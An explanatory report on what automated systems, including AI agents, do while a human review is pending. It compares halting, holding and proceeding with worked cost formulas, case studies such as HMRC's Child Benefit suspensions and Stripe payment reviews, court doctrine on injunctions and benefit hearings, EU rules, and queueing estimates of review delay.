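# What Automated Systems Should Do While a Human Review Is Pending

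## The choice that has to be made before the reviewer answers

In human review of automated decisions, software handles most cases by itself and passes some to a person. Social media platforms use it for posts that may break their rules, payment companies for purchases that may be fraudulent, and hospitals for drug orders that may be unsafe. Developers of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by operating other software, use it for steps such as deleting files or sending money. A flag occurs when a system marks one of its decisions or actions for a person to check.

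Reviewers are slow compared with software, and there are few of them. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023, which were about 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. So a flagged case usually waits. The pending state is the period between the flag and the reviewer's decision. The interim default is what the system does during that period unless someone intervenes. Somebody has to choose this default in advance, because it takes effect before any reviewer has looked at the case.

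### One case from flag to decision

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for a first child in 2026-27. Parents who move abroad generally lose the benefit, and many do not tell HMRC they have left. In 2024 HMRC began to match claims against airline passenger records from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to find claimants who seemed to have been abroad for twelve weeks or more. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, later investigated, and its report *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes the whole process.

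If a parent flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland, across the land border, the passenger records showed a departure but no return, which flagged the claim. In the rollout that began in August 2025, HMRC then opened an enquiry, suspended the payments immediately and wrote to the parent asking for proof of residence within a month: return tickets, a school letter, bank statements, a summary from the family doctor. If the evidence satisfied the staff, payments resumed. If it did not, or if the parent did not reply, the benefit ended. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, made each suspension, so only the record matching was automatic. The suspension was still an interim default, because it applied to flagged claims before anyone had weighed the evidence.

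HMRC had made three choices here, and it could have changed any one of them without touching the others.

HMRC's method for choosing what to flag changed between the 2024 pilot and the rollout. In the pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records first and dropped anyone who still had a job in the UK. For the rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff, judged the payroll check too difficult for them, and moved it to the end of the process. The matching also covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only afterwards.

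HMRC chose how to review people's eligibility. It now sent travellers to most of Europe a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. In the autumn, as more claimants called, it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents.

HMRC also chose what to do while it made enquiries. It could have kept paying, or ended the claim at once and left the parent to contest it. It suspended payment instead, and told the auditors it did so because that was how it ran similar small operations.

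HMRC used the same suspension rule in the pilot and the rollout, but the rule did far more damage in the rollout. In the pilot, 1,411 of the 3,656 claimants whose payments HMRC suspended turned out to be eligible, so their flags were false alarms. In the rollout, HMRC had cleared 14,156 of 23,794 by April 2026. The overturn rate, which is the share of decided cases in which the reviewer rejects the system's first judgment, rose from 39% to 61%. Part of that rise may come from the review rather than the flag, since the National Audit Office thinks telephone confirmation probably lowered the standard of proof. But after HMRC brought back a simplified payroll check, that check alone cleared 5,327 people. HMRC had taken the pilot's high rate of ineligible claims as support for suspending payments immediately, and it kept doing so in the rollout even though it had made the flag less reliable.

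The backlog of undecided flagged cases reached almost 22,000 in late October 2025. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long eligible families had gone without money on average. When HMRC started again in March 2026, it changed the interim default so that payments continue for at least a month while the claimant answers, and stop only if no answer comes. It also restored the payroll check and shortened the forms, so it will not be possible to tell from the new results how much the change of default achieved by itself.

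Lykouris and Weng make the same separation in a mathematical model of content moderation. When a post arrives, the platform decides whether to keep it up or take it down, and that decision stands until a reviewer reverses it. The platform decides separately whether to add the post to the review queue, and later which queued post a reviewer sees next. Platforms commonly use two cut-offs on a score of expected harm. They remove posts above the higher one, keep posts below the lower one, and send those in between to reviewers. These cut-offs determine which posts go to review, but not whether a post is visible while it waits. The model therefore needs a third cut-off, at zero expected harm. The platform keeps the post up if its expected harm is below zero and takes it down otherwise.

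Descriptions of AI agents often conflate the choice of what the system does while a review is pending with the choice of which actions to flag. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists three common patterns of human oversight: approval before the agent acts, review after it acts, and escalation when the system detects a risk signal such as an irreversible step. The first two differ in what happens during the wait, while escalation is mainly about which actions to flag.

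### Halt, hold, proceed and the cases between

Four interim defaults cover nearly every system, and each of them needs a rule for the case in which no answer comes.

- Halt: the system refuses the action or undoes it now, so that it takes effect only if a reviewer restores it. A platform takes a post down, and the post stays down until someone hears the author's appeal.
- Hold: the system suspends the action with everything preserved, so that a reviewer can still release it or cancel it. A payment sits in a queue, neither collected nor refused.
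- Proceed: the system lets the action take effect now and leaves the reviewer to reverse it later, if that is possible. A post that someone has reported stays up until a moderator reaches it.
- Partial action: the system allows a limited version of the action during the wait. A platform leaves the post up but shows it to fewer people.
- Expiry rule: what happens when the time allowed for review runs out and nobody has decided. An approval request lapses, and the system treats the silence as a refusal.

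One setting can determine whether a payment system proceeds or holds during a review, even if the flags and reviewers are identical. Stripe's *Review payments* describes the ordinary arrangement, which is to proceed. The payment company has typically processed a payment before the merchant's reviewer sees it, and the reviewer either approves or refunds it. A merchant can hold instead by having the card authorised and collecting the money later, a step known as capture. Stripe's *Review uncaptured payments* explains that the reviewer then sees a cancel button in place of the refund button, because no money has moved. Approving the review does not capture the payment, so the hold continues after the review until someone, or software set up to do it, captures it.

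The action does not happen under either a halt or a hold, but the two differ in what remains to be released. HMRC's suspension was a hold, because HMRC reinstated eligible claims and backdated the money. For an AI agent, preserving everything takes some engineering. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the complete request, with its parameters and risk assessment, and resumes from exactly where it stopped once the request is approved. *Right to History* (2026) describes a more cautious design that rechecks permissions after approval, because they may have changed during the wait. This caution seems right for any hold longer than a few minutes, because the circumstances that made the request sensible can also change.

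Aviation had names for hold and proceed well before AI agents existed. Under management by consent, the automation may not act until the pilot agrees, while under management by exception it can act on its own initiative. *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred management by consent and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference moved toward management by exception when time was short, the workload was high, or the task was unimportant. The pilots evidently did not think one default suits every action, though the survey measured stated preferences, not safety outcomes.

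The terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" describe a related distinction. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, adopt a strict version of it from Baum and Laux. A person is in the loop if the process produces no output without them, and on the loop if they stand outside the process and can correct what it produces. The reviewer is therefore in the loop when the system holds and on the loop when it proceeds. They also warn that a person who routinely approves everything provides no oversight, so holding is not safe by definition.

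Expiry rules vary. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, a guide for programmers who release software through that service, describes a fixed limit: a job that needs approval fails automatically if it doesn't get it within 30 days. In the design of *Right to History*, a timeout counts as a rejection, but only if the operator has configured a timeout. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a scheme for governing companies' AI agents, lets each organisation decide whether an unanswered request ends the action or leaves it on hold. An expiry rule can also move a case from one default to another. In HMRC's revised process, the default changes from proceed to hold after a month without a reply, and the benefit ends after another month.

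### The two errors and who suffers them

While a review is pending, a system can stop something harmless or let something harmful through. Halting or holding risks the first error, proceeding risks the second, and partial action accepts a smaller amount of each. Even if the reviewer eventually decides every case correctly, a family whose payment was held has already gone a month without the money, and readers have already seen a harmful post that was left up. Choosing a default therefore means comparing how likely each error is and how much harm it would do during the wait, and that harm depends a good deal on who bears it.

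Taking down a harmless post hurts its author and intended readers, while leaving up a harmful one hurts the people who see it or whom it attacks. The harm from leaving a post up depends on its audience. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats the harm from a post in the review queue as proportional to the views it will collect, which nobody knows when the post arrives.

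Holding a payment for review makes an honest customer wait and may lose the merchant the sale, but letting a fraudulent payment through costs the cardholder, the merchant or the bank money. Stripe points out that the wait need not do any harm. A shop that takes two days to pack a parcel can review the order in that time without the customer noticing, though a shop that sells downloads has no packing time to use.

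Clinical orders are different because both errors can harm the same patient. If the system blocks a sound order, the patient goes without a drug, and if it lets an unsound one through, the patient takes a harmful one. The hospital is comparing two risks to one person rather than trading one group's interests against another's, and the urgency of the treatment can determine which risk is greater.

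When an AI agent stops needlessly, it usually hurts the person who gave it the task. A harmful action may hurt that person too, or someone who never used the agent, such as a customer whose records it deletes. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they would do if wrong. It also describes how needless stops can lead to harmful actions, because a user who is asked for permission too often starts to click "approve" by reflex, even when the request is dangerous.

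### Why there is always a default

A system can still affect people while it holds an action and waits for a reviewer, so hold is not a neutral option. Suppose a driverless car meets a junction it cannot interpret, asks a remote assistant for help, and stops where it is. By the definitions above, it has put crossing the junction on hold, but it has also taken another action by blocking a lane of traffic. No reviewer approved the blocking, and nobody can undo the delay to the drivers behind it.

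Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, makes a similar distinction after robotaxis stalled during a power outage in San Francisco, classifying a car's automation partly by what it does while it waits for help. If the car keeps moving safely, or brings itself to a stop that leaves little risk, Smith would class it as level 4 on the standard scale of driving automation, meaning it does not depend on a human to take over. If it simply pauses in an active lane, which a human driver would not do, Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better description, meaning a human must be ready to take over.

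The definitions still apply in this case, but "hold" is incomplete until one names the action on hold and describes what the system does instead. Pulling over to the kerb and waiting there would be a partial action, and would be better than waiting in the traffic lane. Waiting is easier for the agent in *Agent-First Tool API* because it can work on other tasks while one request awaits approval, which a car in a traffic lane cannot do.

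If waiting is itself an action, then a system whose designers never chose an interim default still has one, which is whatever the software does. XenForo, a program for running internet forums, lets forum owners sell digital goods through Stripe. In 2018 a user, Liam W, reported in *Stripe charges requiring manual review shouldn't confirm payment* that the program treated a payment as complete as soon as Stripe announced a successful charge, without checking whether a review was pending. Buyers could get the goods while the seller was still deciding whether to refund the money. The default was to proceed, and it seems that nobody had chosen it.

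The proposed repair was a few lines of code that completed a sale only if Stripe had marked the payment as authorised. According to a later post in the same thread, the program then left payments under review unprocessed, as intended, but ignored the message that Stripe sends when a review closes. Instead of proceeding during a review, the system now held the purchase indefinitely, so a buyer could pay, pass the review and still receive nothing. Much later, in version 2.3.4, another user, named relative, reported in *Can't approve transactions held for review on Stripe payment gateway* that approving a payment produced an error, because Stripe's closing message lacked the details XenForo needed to find the original purchase. A forum owner could not have learned any of this from Stripe's settings. The surest way to find out what a system does while it waits is to flag a test case and leave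 the review unanswered.

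## Comparing the costs of stopping, holding and going ahead

Whoever sets an interim default has to do so without knowing which flags are right. They can still estimate what each default would cost on average over many similar cases, and choose the cheapest. The comparison needs three quantities:

- p is the chance that the flag is right and the action really is harmful.
- H(t) is the harm that a harmful action does if it proceeds during a review of length t, counting only the harm that the reviewer cannot undo afterwards.
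- D(t) is the loss from holding a harmless action for the same time.

Proceeding does damage only when the flag is right, so its average cost is p × H(t). Holding does damage only when the flag is a false alarm, which has probability 1 − p, so its average cost is (1 − p) × D(t). The system should proceed when

p × H(t) < (1 − p) × D(t)

and hold when the inequality runs the other way.

The same rule can be written as a cut-off, with the system holding an action whenever p is greater than D(t) / (D(t) + H(t)). If a wrong release would do ten times as much harm as a wrong hold, the cut-off is one in eleven, or about 9%. Holding an action can then be right even though nine flags in ten are false alarms. The argument that a system should not interfere because its flags are mostly wrong is valid only if the two errors do about the same harm.

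The rule assumes that the reviewer eventually reaches the right answer and takes equally long under either default. If reviewers handle held cases faster than released ones, each side of the inequality needs its own t. The rule also excludes harm that the reviewer can reverse. If the bank can recall a large payment in full, H(t) is close to zero, apart from the trouble of recalling it.

Halting an action costs as much as holding it, plus whatever it takes to restore the action if it was harmless, such as making a customer place an order again. Halting costs less only where keeping an action ready for release is itself costly or unsafe. A partial action lets through some of the harm if the full action is harmful, and causes some of the delay if it is harmless. If p is the probability that the full action is harmful, the average cost of a partial action is p times the cost of that harm plus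 (1 − p) times the cost of that delay. The best default is the option with the lowest average cost.

### A payment of £2,000

Suppose a bank flags a payment of £2,000, and 20% of such flags are right. If the bank sends a fraudulent payment, 70% of the money, or £1,400, cannot be recovered. Proceeding therefore costs £280 on average (20% of £1,400). Holding a legitimate payment costs the payer £15 a day. Since 80% of flagged payments are legitimate, a hold costs £12 a day on average. A hold is therefore cheaper if the review will take less than about 23 days (£280 ÷ £12).

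If only 1% of the flags are right, proceeding costs £14 on average and holding costs £14.85 a day, so holding is cheaper only if it lasts less than about 23 hours. The break-even point was three weeks in the previous case, with the same amount at risk and the same cost of delay, because the flags were much more reliable.

The bank should compare the 23 days in the first result with the time the review still needs, not with the time it has already held the payment. Suppose it has held the payment for 20 days and the review needs another ten. The loss from the first 20 days has happened whatever the bank does now. Holding for ten more days costs £120 on average and releasing still costs £280, so the bank should go on holding. The time already spent waiting matters only if it suggests that the review will take much longer.

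The bank could also send part of the money. Suppose it sends £500 at once, which covers the payer's most urgent bill, and holds the rest. The delay would then cost an honest payer £3 a day instead of £15. The bank would lose £350 if the payment were fraudulent. Averaged over honest and fraudulent payments, the bank's loss would be £70 and the delay would cost £2.40 a day.

| Length of review | Hold everything | Send £500, hold the rest | Send everything |
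|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | £36 | £77 | £280 |
| 14 days | £168 | £104 | £280 |
| 60 days | £720 | £214 | £280 |
| 100 days | £1,200 | £310 | £280 |

Sending £500 is the cheapest option for reviews of between about 7 and 87 days, because it carries a quarter of the risk of the full payment but removes four fifths of the cost of delay. If it removed only a quarter of that cost, it would never be cheaper than both of the other options, however long the review took. On these figures, taking part of an action has no value in itself, so the designer has to find a part that carries much of the benefit and little of the harm.

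### When the harm happens

In the payment example, a fraud does all its harm at the moment of transfer, so a longer review doesn't make it worse. The harm from holding the payment, however, grows each day. A longer review therefore strengthens the case for going ahead.

Other harms build up for as long as the action continues. If a thief takes over an account and sends more scam messages from it each day than the day before, H(t) grows faster and faster. Leaving the account open might be acceptable during a ten-minute review but indefensible during a ten-day one, so a longer review favours holding in this case.

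The harm from a post tends to come early. Suppose a post collects half of its remaining views every six hours. After a day it has had about 94% of its eventual views, so taking it down then prevents only about 6% of the exposure. If the review takes a day, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the platform leaves the post up in the meantime, and very little on what the reviewer decides.

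A harmless post may also lose its audience while it waits. A post about tonight's match, for example, never regains the views it misses during a hold. The number of views in the waiting period then multiplies both sides of the inequality and cancels out. The platform needs to know only whether an average view of such a post does more harm than good, however long the queue is. This is one way to understand the cut-off at zero expected harm in Lykouris and Weng's model. If a harmless post would get the same views a day later, D(t) is smaller and a hold becomes more attractive.

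The harm from holding can accelerate when an illness goes untreated. Suppose a hospital's software flags a drug order, and there is a 10% chance that the drug is wrong, in which case it would do 100 units of harm at once. Going ahead therefore does 10 units of harm on average. Suppose delaying a sound order for t hours does t² units of harm, so one unit after an hour and 25 after five. Holding then does less harm on average than going ahead if the review takes less than about three hours and twenty minutes. If delay did a constant one unit of harm an hour, that limit would be about eleven hours.

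Because the cost of holding accelerates, the average waiting time is also misleading. In the hospital example, if every review takes three hours, holding costs 8.1 units, so the hospital should hold. If half the reviews take one hour and half take five, the average wait is still three hours, but holding costs 11.7 units on average, so the hospital should proceed. Whoever applies the rule needs some idea of how long the slowest reviews take, as well as the typical ones.

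### Keeping options open

Economists use the term "option value" for the value of being able to wait before taking an irreversible step. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a stretch of wild land, which is hard to reverse, when more information about its value will arrive later. They showed that developing now can be a mistake even if its average benefits exceed its average costs, and even for someone who does not mind risk, because it gives up the chance to use that information. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year, and showed that people who replace an uncertain future with their best single estimate of it take irreversible steps too readily.

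The payment example shows how much the chance to wait can be worth. If the bank had to commit itself today, sending the money would cost £280 on average. Cancelling the payment for good might cost an honest payer £400, which makes the average cost £320. A three-day hold costs £36 and then lets the bank do whichever is right, so the chance to wait is worth £244, the difference between £36 and the £280 cost of sending the money. A bank that treated the payment as legitimate because it probably is would make the mistake Henry described.

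The inequality already includes this value, because H(t) counts only what the reviewer cannot undo and D(t) assumes that the reviewer can still release the action. Adding a bonus for the reversible choice would count the same advantage twice.

Holding can also be irreversible, because a deadline can pass during the wait. Suppose the £2,000 is a deposit on a flat, due on the fifth day, and an honest payer who misses the deadline loses £1,000. The expected loss from a hold rises by £800 on that day. The bank should hold the payment if the review will finish on day four, but send it if the review will finish on day six. Designers who classify actions as reversible or irreversible before choosing defaults should classify the hold too.

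### What courts do before a trial or hearing

Judges have to make this comparison whenever someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that requires or forbids something until the trial. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, put it as a formula. The judge should grant the injunction only if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge agrees. An injunction that forbids an action is a hold on that action, so this is the same inequality in different letters. Posner called the formula new but the analysis standard, and cited an article from 1978 by John Leubsdorf, who had proposed that judges minimise the expected irreparable loss of legal rights.

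Hospital Products, the surgical stapler manufacturer in the case, had announced that it was ending its contract with its American distributor. The distributor was left with unsold staplers, worth between $10 million and almost $30 million on various estimates, which dealers might now be reluctant to buy. Normally that loss would not count for much, since the distributor could win damages at trial. Posner treated it as irreparable because the manufacturer was insolvent and would probably never pay the damages.

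On the other side, the distributor had posted a $5 million bond, from which the manufacturer could claim if the injunction turned out to be a mistake. This reduced the harm to the manufacturer but did not remove it, because the manufacturer would still have to prove its losses and the money might arrive too late to save the company. Whether a loss is reparable can therefore depend on who will be able to pay for it later, which a designer can change. For example, a marketplace that keeps a deposit from its sellers can release a flagged payment that it would otherwise have to hold.

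Courts have also had to decide whether a government may stop someone's benefits before hearing their side. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the claimants were New Yorkers on welfare. The city let them object in writing before it stopped their payments, but gave them a full hearing only afterwards and repaid the missing money if they won. In this report's terms, the city held the payments during the review.

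The Court decided that the city must keep paying until the claimant had been heard in person. It accepted that this would cost money and that the state would probably never recover payments to ineligible people. But an eligible claimant whose payments stop may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", and back pay months later does not undo the hunger. The Court added that people who must spend their days finding food are less able to argue their case. Holding payments can therefore make the review less accurate, an effect that the simple formula leaves out. The Court also noted that earlier hearings would reduce the expense.

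Six years later the Court came to the opposite result for disability benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints, it set out three factors for deciding what procedure someone is owed:

- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will get the decision wrong, and how much further safeguards would help;
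- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

These three factors correspond roughly to D(t), 1 − p and H(t), though the second also covers the design of the review. Eldridge could expect to wait more than a year between losing his payments and getting a decision after a hearing, and the Court agreed that the length of this wait mattered. But it found the likely hardship smaller than in *Goldberg*, because disability benefits do not depend on financial need and a claimant who became destitute could apply for welfare. It also expected fewer mistakes, since most decisions rested on doctors' written reports.

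The same arithmetic applies to HMRC's suspension of Child Benefit. If HMRC could recover nothing from ineligible families, each week of continued payment to one of them would lose £27.05 for a first child. At the pilot's overturn rate of 39%, suspension was the cheaper default unless a week without the money did an eligible family more than about £42 of harm. At the rollout's 61%, that threshold fell to about £17. A family that expects the money back may lose less than £17 in the first week and much more in the tenth, when it has run out of people to borrow from. Suspension during a short enquiry was not obviously wrong, even in the rollout, but HMRC could not have made the comparison without a figure for the average wait.

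### Unknown odds, unequal burdens and rights

A rough estimate of p is often enough. If the review of the £2,000 payment will take three days, the cut-off is 3.1%, so a bank that thinks p is between 5% and 50% should hold. Errors close to the cut-off also cost little. If the bank holds when p is really 2%, it loses about £16 a payment compared with the better choice. Not knowing p is a bigger problem when a very small p multiplies a very large H(t), as when an AI agent asks to delete a company's only copy of its records. The right choice then depends on whether the chance of disaster is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, and few organisations have enough cases to tell.

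Figures from past reviews can also mislead. The parties in *Mathews* cited reversal rates ranging from 3.3% overall to 58.6% for the reconsideration decisions that claimants had appealed. Using the higher rate as the false-alarm rate for all decisions would assume that people who never appealed were wronged as often as people who did. The Court treated the rates as relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove the original decision unreasonable.

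The complaint that the costs fall on different people is harder to answer. The formula adds a fraud victim's loss to an honest payer's inconvenience as if one person suffered both. Posner likewise adds third parties' harms to whichever side they belong on. But a cost of £15 a day that merely inconveniences one payer can make another miss a meal. If the bank counts the second payer's loss three times, the break-even point falls from 23 days to about eight. This kind of weighting explains much of the difference between *Goldberg* and *Mathews*, since in both cases the government withheld money that it would repay if the claimant won.

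An average can also hide a group for whom the flag is nearly always wrong, such as the HMRC claimants who came home over the Irish land border. Using a single p for all claimants puts this group on hold because of what is true of other people. Estimating p separately for any group that the system is known to wrongly flag would address this. An innocent person outside those groups would still bear a loss so that others may be safer. Compensation would help, and the injunction bond is one form of it.

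Some people will object to comparing costs at all, because they believe rights should not be traded against costs. Adding up costs does lead to some conclusions that are hard to accept. Suppose a stadium could save 50,000 spectators a minute each by letting guards throw out anyone whom a face-recognition system matches to a list of banned fans, without checking the match first. That would save more than 800 hours, and with enough spectators the time saved would outweigh the public humiliation of an innocent one. Most people would not think the time saved justified the humiliation.

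The courts offer little support for a complete ban on weighing. Even in *Goldberg*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled as it did because it found that the claimant's interest outweighed the state's. Justice Black dissented, partly because such a method gave no indication of "what tomorrow's balance will be", and the decision in *Mathews* tends to support him. In many cases, both sides can also claim a right, as when one person has a right to publish a post and another has a right not to be defamed by it. A reasonable position is that rights come first, so a designer would rule out any default that does to someone what nobody may do without a hearing or a check, and then choose the remaining default with the lowest costs.

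### When to use a fixed rule

A fixed rule gives every case of a certain kind the same default. The alternative is to estimate the costs case by case. Software must make those estimates, because an interim default takes effect before a reviewer has seen the case and is needed mainly when no person has time to weigh each case properly.

Fixed rules are better when every plausible estimate gives the same answer, as with the three-day review of the payment, because estimating then adds work without changing the decision. They are also better when the only available estimate comes from the system or organisation whose reliability is in question. A fixed rule will still be wrong for unusual cases. The Court in *Mathews* accepted this, saying that procedural rules should reflect the risk of error in typical cases, not rare exceptions.

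European data protection law contains a fixed hold of this kind. Under Article 18 of the 2016 General Data Protection Regulation, *Right to restriction of processing*, a person who disputes the accuracy of data that an organisation holds about them can require it to restrict their use while it checks. The organisation may store the data, but may otherwise use them only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights, or for important reasons of public interest. Someone who has objected to the processing itself can require the same restriction while the organisation works out whether its grounds override the person's.

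The person does not have to show that the data are probably wrong. This makes sense, because the organisation would otherwise be judging how likely its own records are to be wrong. The hold also covers deletion, which will generally need the person's permission, according to the Irish regulator's guidance, the Data Protection Commission's *The right of restriction (Article 18 of the GDPR)*. The restriction lasts for as long as the organisation needs to verify the data, and the organisation must inform the person before lifting it.

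However, a decision can still go ahead while some of the data it depends on are on hold. Suppose a lender's file contains a missed payment that the applicant disputes. Article 18 stops the lender from using that entry during the check, but leaves open what happens to the loan application. The lender might wait, decide on the rest of the file, or turn the applicant down for lack of information. Each of these is an interim default with different costs.

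The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which is recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text in its fifth paragraph. An organisation using such a system may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The hold applies whatever the software's confidence level, and it does not lapse if nobody confirms the match.

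The Act imposes this requirement because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person concerned, according to its preamble (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*). The preamble also states that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. The two people who confirm a match may come from the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and an automatic software log of their confirmations can be enough. The legislators evidently wanted to keep D(t) small by making the review quick, rather than by exempting matches that look certain.

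The organisation must hold any action based on the match. If a guard keeps a visitor at the gate until the second checker arrives, the guard has arguably already acted on the match, and the delay falls on the visitor. On that reading, the visitor should be free to walk on during the check. This would be a poor result if the match were correct and the visitor dangerous, which may explain why the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Legislators can thus weigh the consequences for a whole category in advance, which the officer who sees the match cannot do on the spot.

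None of this is binding yet. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, as the law firm Cooley explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private stadium that installs face recognition before December 2027 and leaves the design unchanged may therefore never have to follow the two-person rule.

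## Estimating how long the review will take

Many of the answers in the previous section depended on t, the length of the review. If only 1% of a bank's flags are right, it should hold a £2,000 payment for a twelve-hour review but send it if the review will take two days. The bank must choose before the review begins, so it needs a forecast of t. If the forecast is bad, the bank can pick the wrong default even if it knows every cost exactly.

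A case usually spends longer waiting for a free reviewer than being read, and the wait depends on the other cases in the queue. An organisation can therefore forecast the delay from three counts it probably already has: how many flags arrive each day, how many cases its reviewers decide each day, and how many cases are waiting now.

### From counts to waiting times

Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, connects these counts:

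average number of cases in the system = arrivals per day × average days each case spends there

By Little's law, if 80 cases arrive each day and each spends half a day in the system, the system will hold 40 cases on average. The law holds even if cases arrive irregularly, and in whatever order reviewers take them, as long as cases leave about as fast as they arrive over the period.

The law is most useful when rearranged to estimate the wait. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on overloaded review, gives the expected wait as the backlog divided by the number of cases the reviewers complete per day. HMRC could have estimated its Child Benefit delays this way when the backlog reached almost 22,000. If its staff were closing, say, 1,000 cases a week, a family joining the queue faced about 22 weeks without the money. The estimate is rough, because HMRC's queue was far from steady,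 but it would have shown that this was no longer a short enquiry.

The average wait of decided cases is too low an estimate because the slowest cases are still in the queue. Suppose a team flagged 100 cases a month ago, decided 60 of them in three days each, and has not reached the other 40. The decided cases give an estimate of three days, but the average wait for all 100 is already almost 14 days and still rising.

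### Why delay rises so steeply

The simplest model of a queue gives the average time from flag to decision as

mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates in cases per day. Here is what it gives for a team that can clear 100 cases a day.

| Arrivals a day | Average time | Average number of undecided cases | One case in twenty takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.2 hours | 4 | 3.6 hours |
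| 95 | 4.8 hours | 19 | 14.4 hours |
| 99 | 24 hours | 99 | 3 days |
| 105 | no limit | grows by 5 a day | no limit |

If a team can review 100 cases a day, going from 80 cases a day to 99 adds less than a quarter to the work but makes the average case take twenty times as long. The team cannot save idle time for later, so when a few cases happen to arrive together, it has only its spare capacity to clear the extra cases. Ten extra cases take half a day to clear if the team has room for 20 more a day, and ten days if it has room for one.

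At 105 arrivals a day, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing. After a month the backlog is only about 150 cases, or a day and a half of work, which a manager might attribute to a busy few weeks. After a year it is more than 1,800 cases.

The model assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate and that review times vary randomly, with many short ones and a few long ones. It also treats the team as a single fast reviewer who works around the clock and takes cases in order of arrival. Real teams violate all of these assumptions, but some violations matter more than others.

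Suppose the team is ten people who each need 2.4 hours per case. It can still clear 100 cases a day, but no case can be finished faster than one person can read it, so at 80 arrivals a day the average review time is about 2.9 hours instead of 1.2. At 99 arrivals a day the difference hardly matters, because nearly all the time is spent waiting. Office hours matter more. If nobody works at weekends, a case flagged on Friday evening waits until Monday even if the queue is empty, so a default that suits Tuesday morning may be wrong for Friday night.

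The forecast is also least reliable when a team is near capacity, which is when it matters most. If a team can review 100 cases a day and expects 95, but might get anywhere from 92 to 98, the average time could be anywhere from three to twelve hours. A team this close to its limit should choose a default that would be acceptable for three hours or for twelve.

The last column of the table matters in the hospital example, where the harm from delaying a sound drug order grows with t². Holding the order was the better choice if every review took three hours. But in this model, review times vary so much that the average of t² is twice the square of the average time. With a mean of three hours, holding therefore causes 16.2 units of expected harm, compared with 10 for going ahead. The hospital should hold only if the mean is below about two hours and twenty minutes.

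Reviewers may also speed up when the queue grows, and then the overload won't appear in the waiting times. Naito cites research finding that patent examiners search less and grant more when they have less time per application, and that the patents they grant are then less likely to be valid. So if waits stay stable while arrivals rise, that is a reason to check the decisions.

### Surges, and the work that waiting creates

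Suppose 1,000 extra cases arrive at once for a team that clears 100 a day and normally receives 80. The backlog shrinks by 20 cases a day, so the team needs 50 days to clear it. If the team takes cases in order, the first ordinary case after the surge waits ten days. The 4,000 ordinary cases that arrive during those 50 days all wait longer than they would have without the surge.

The total delay grows with the square of the surge, because a bigger surge delays more cases and delays each of them for longer. Here, a surge of 1,000 causes 25,000 case-days of delay (1,000² ÷ (2 × 20)), and a surge of 2,000 would cause 100,000. HMRC caused its own surge by opening thousands of enquiries within a few months. An organisation that controls when it flags people can avoid this by flagging them only as fast as its staff can decide their cases.

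People whose cases are on hold also call to ask what is happening, send the same payment again, or appeal, and each of these may take a reviewer's time. A taxpayer waiting for a refund may call more than once. Suppose that each day one in fifty of the people waiting calls, and that a call takes as long as a review. With 1,000 people waiting, there are 20 calls a day, which uses up all the team's spare capacity, so the backlog never shrinks. Above 1,000, the backlog grows even if ordinary arrivals are no higher than before.

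Below that point the team recovers, but slowly. A surge of 500 takes about 35 days to clear, compared with 25 without the calls, and a surge of 900 takes about 115 days, compared with 45. A recovery plan that leaves out the calls could therefore work well for several small surges and then be badly wrong for a large one. A message telling people where their case stands can also shorten the queue without any extra reviews, if it stops them from calling.

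### Cases that never reach the front

Few organisations with a long queue take cases strictly in order. Social media platforms first review the posts they expect to do the most harm, and hospitals first read urgent scans. This is sensible, but it makes other cases wait longer and doesn't reduce the total waiting time.

The team with 95 arrivals a day might get 50 urgent cases and 45 routine ones. If reviewers put down a routine case whenever an urgent one comes in, urgent cases take 29 minutes on average and routine ones take 9.6 hours. The average over all cases is still 4.8 hours.

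If urgent cases rise to 60 a day, the total becomes 105. Urgent cases still take only 36 minutes. The whole shortfall is in routine cases, of which 45 arrive each day and 40 get a decision. A manager who watched only the urgent queue would see nothing wrong. If urgent cases reached 100 a day, reviewers would have no time for routine cases.

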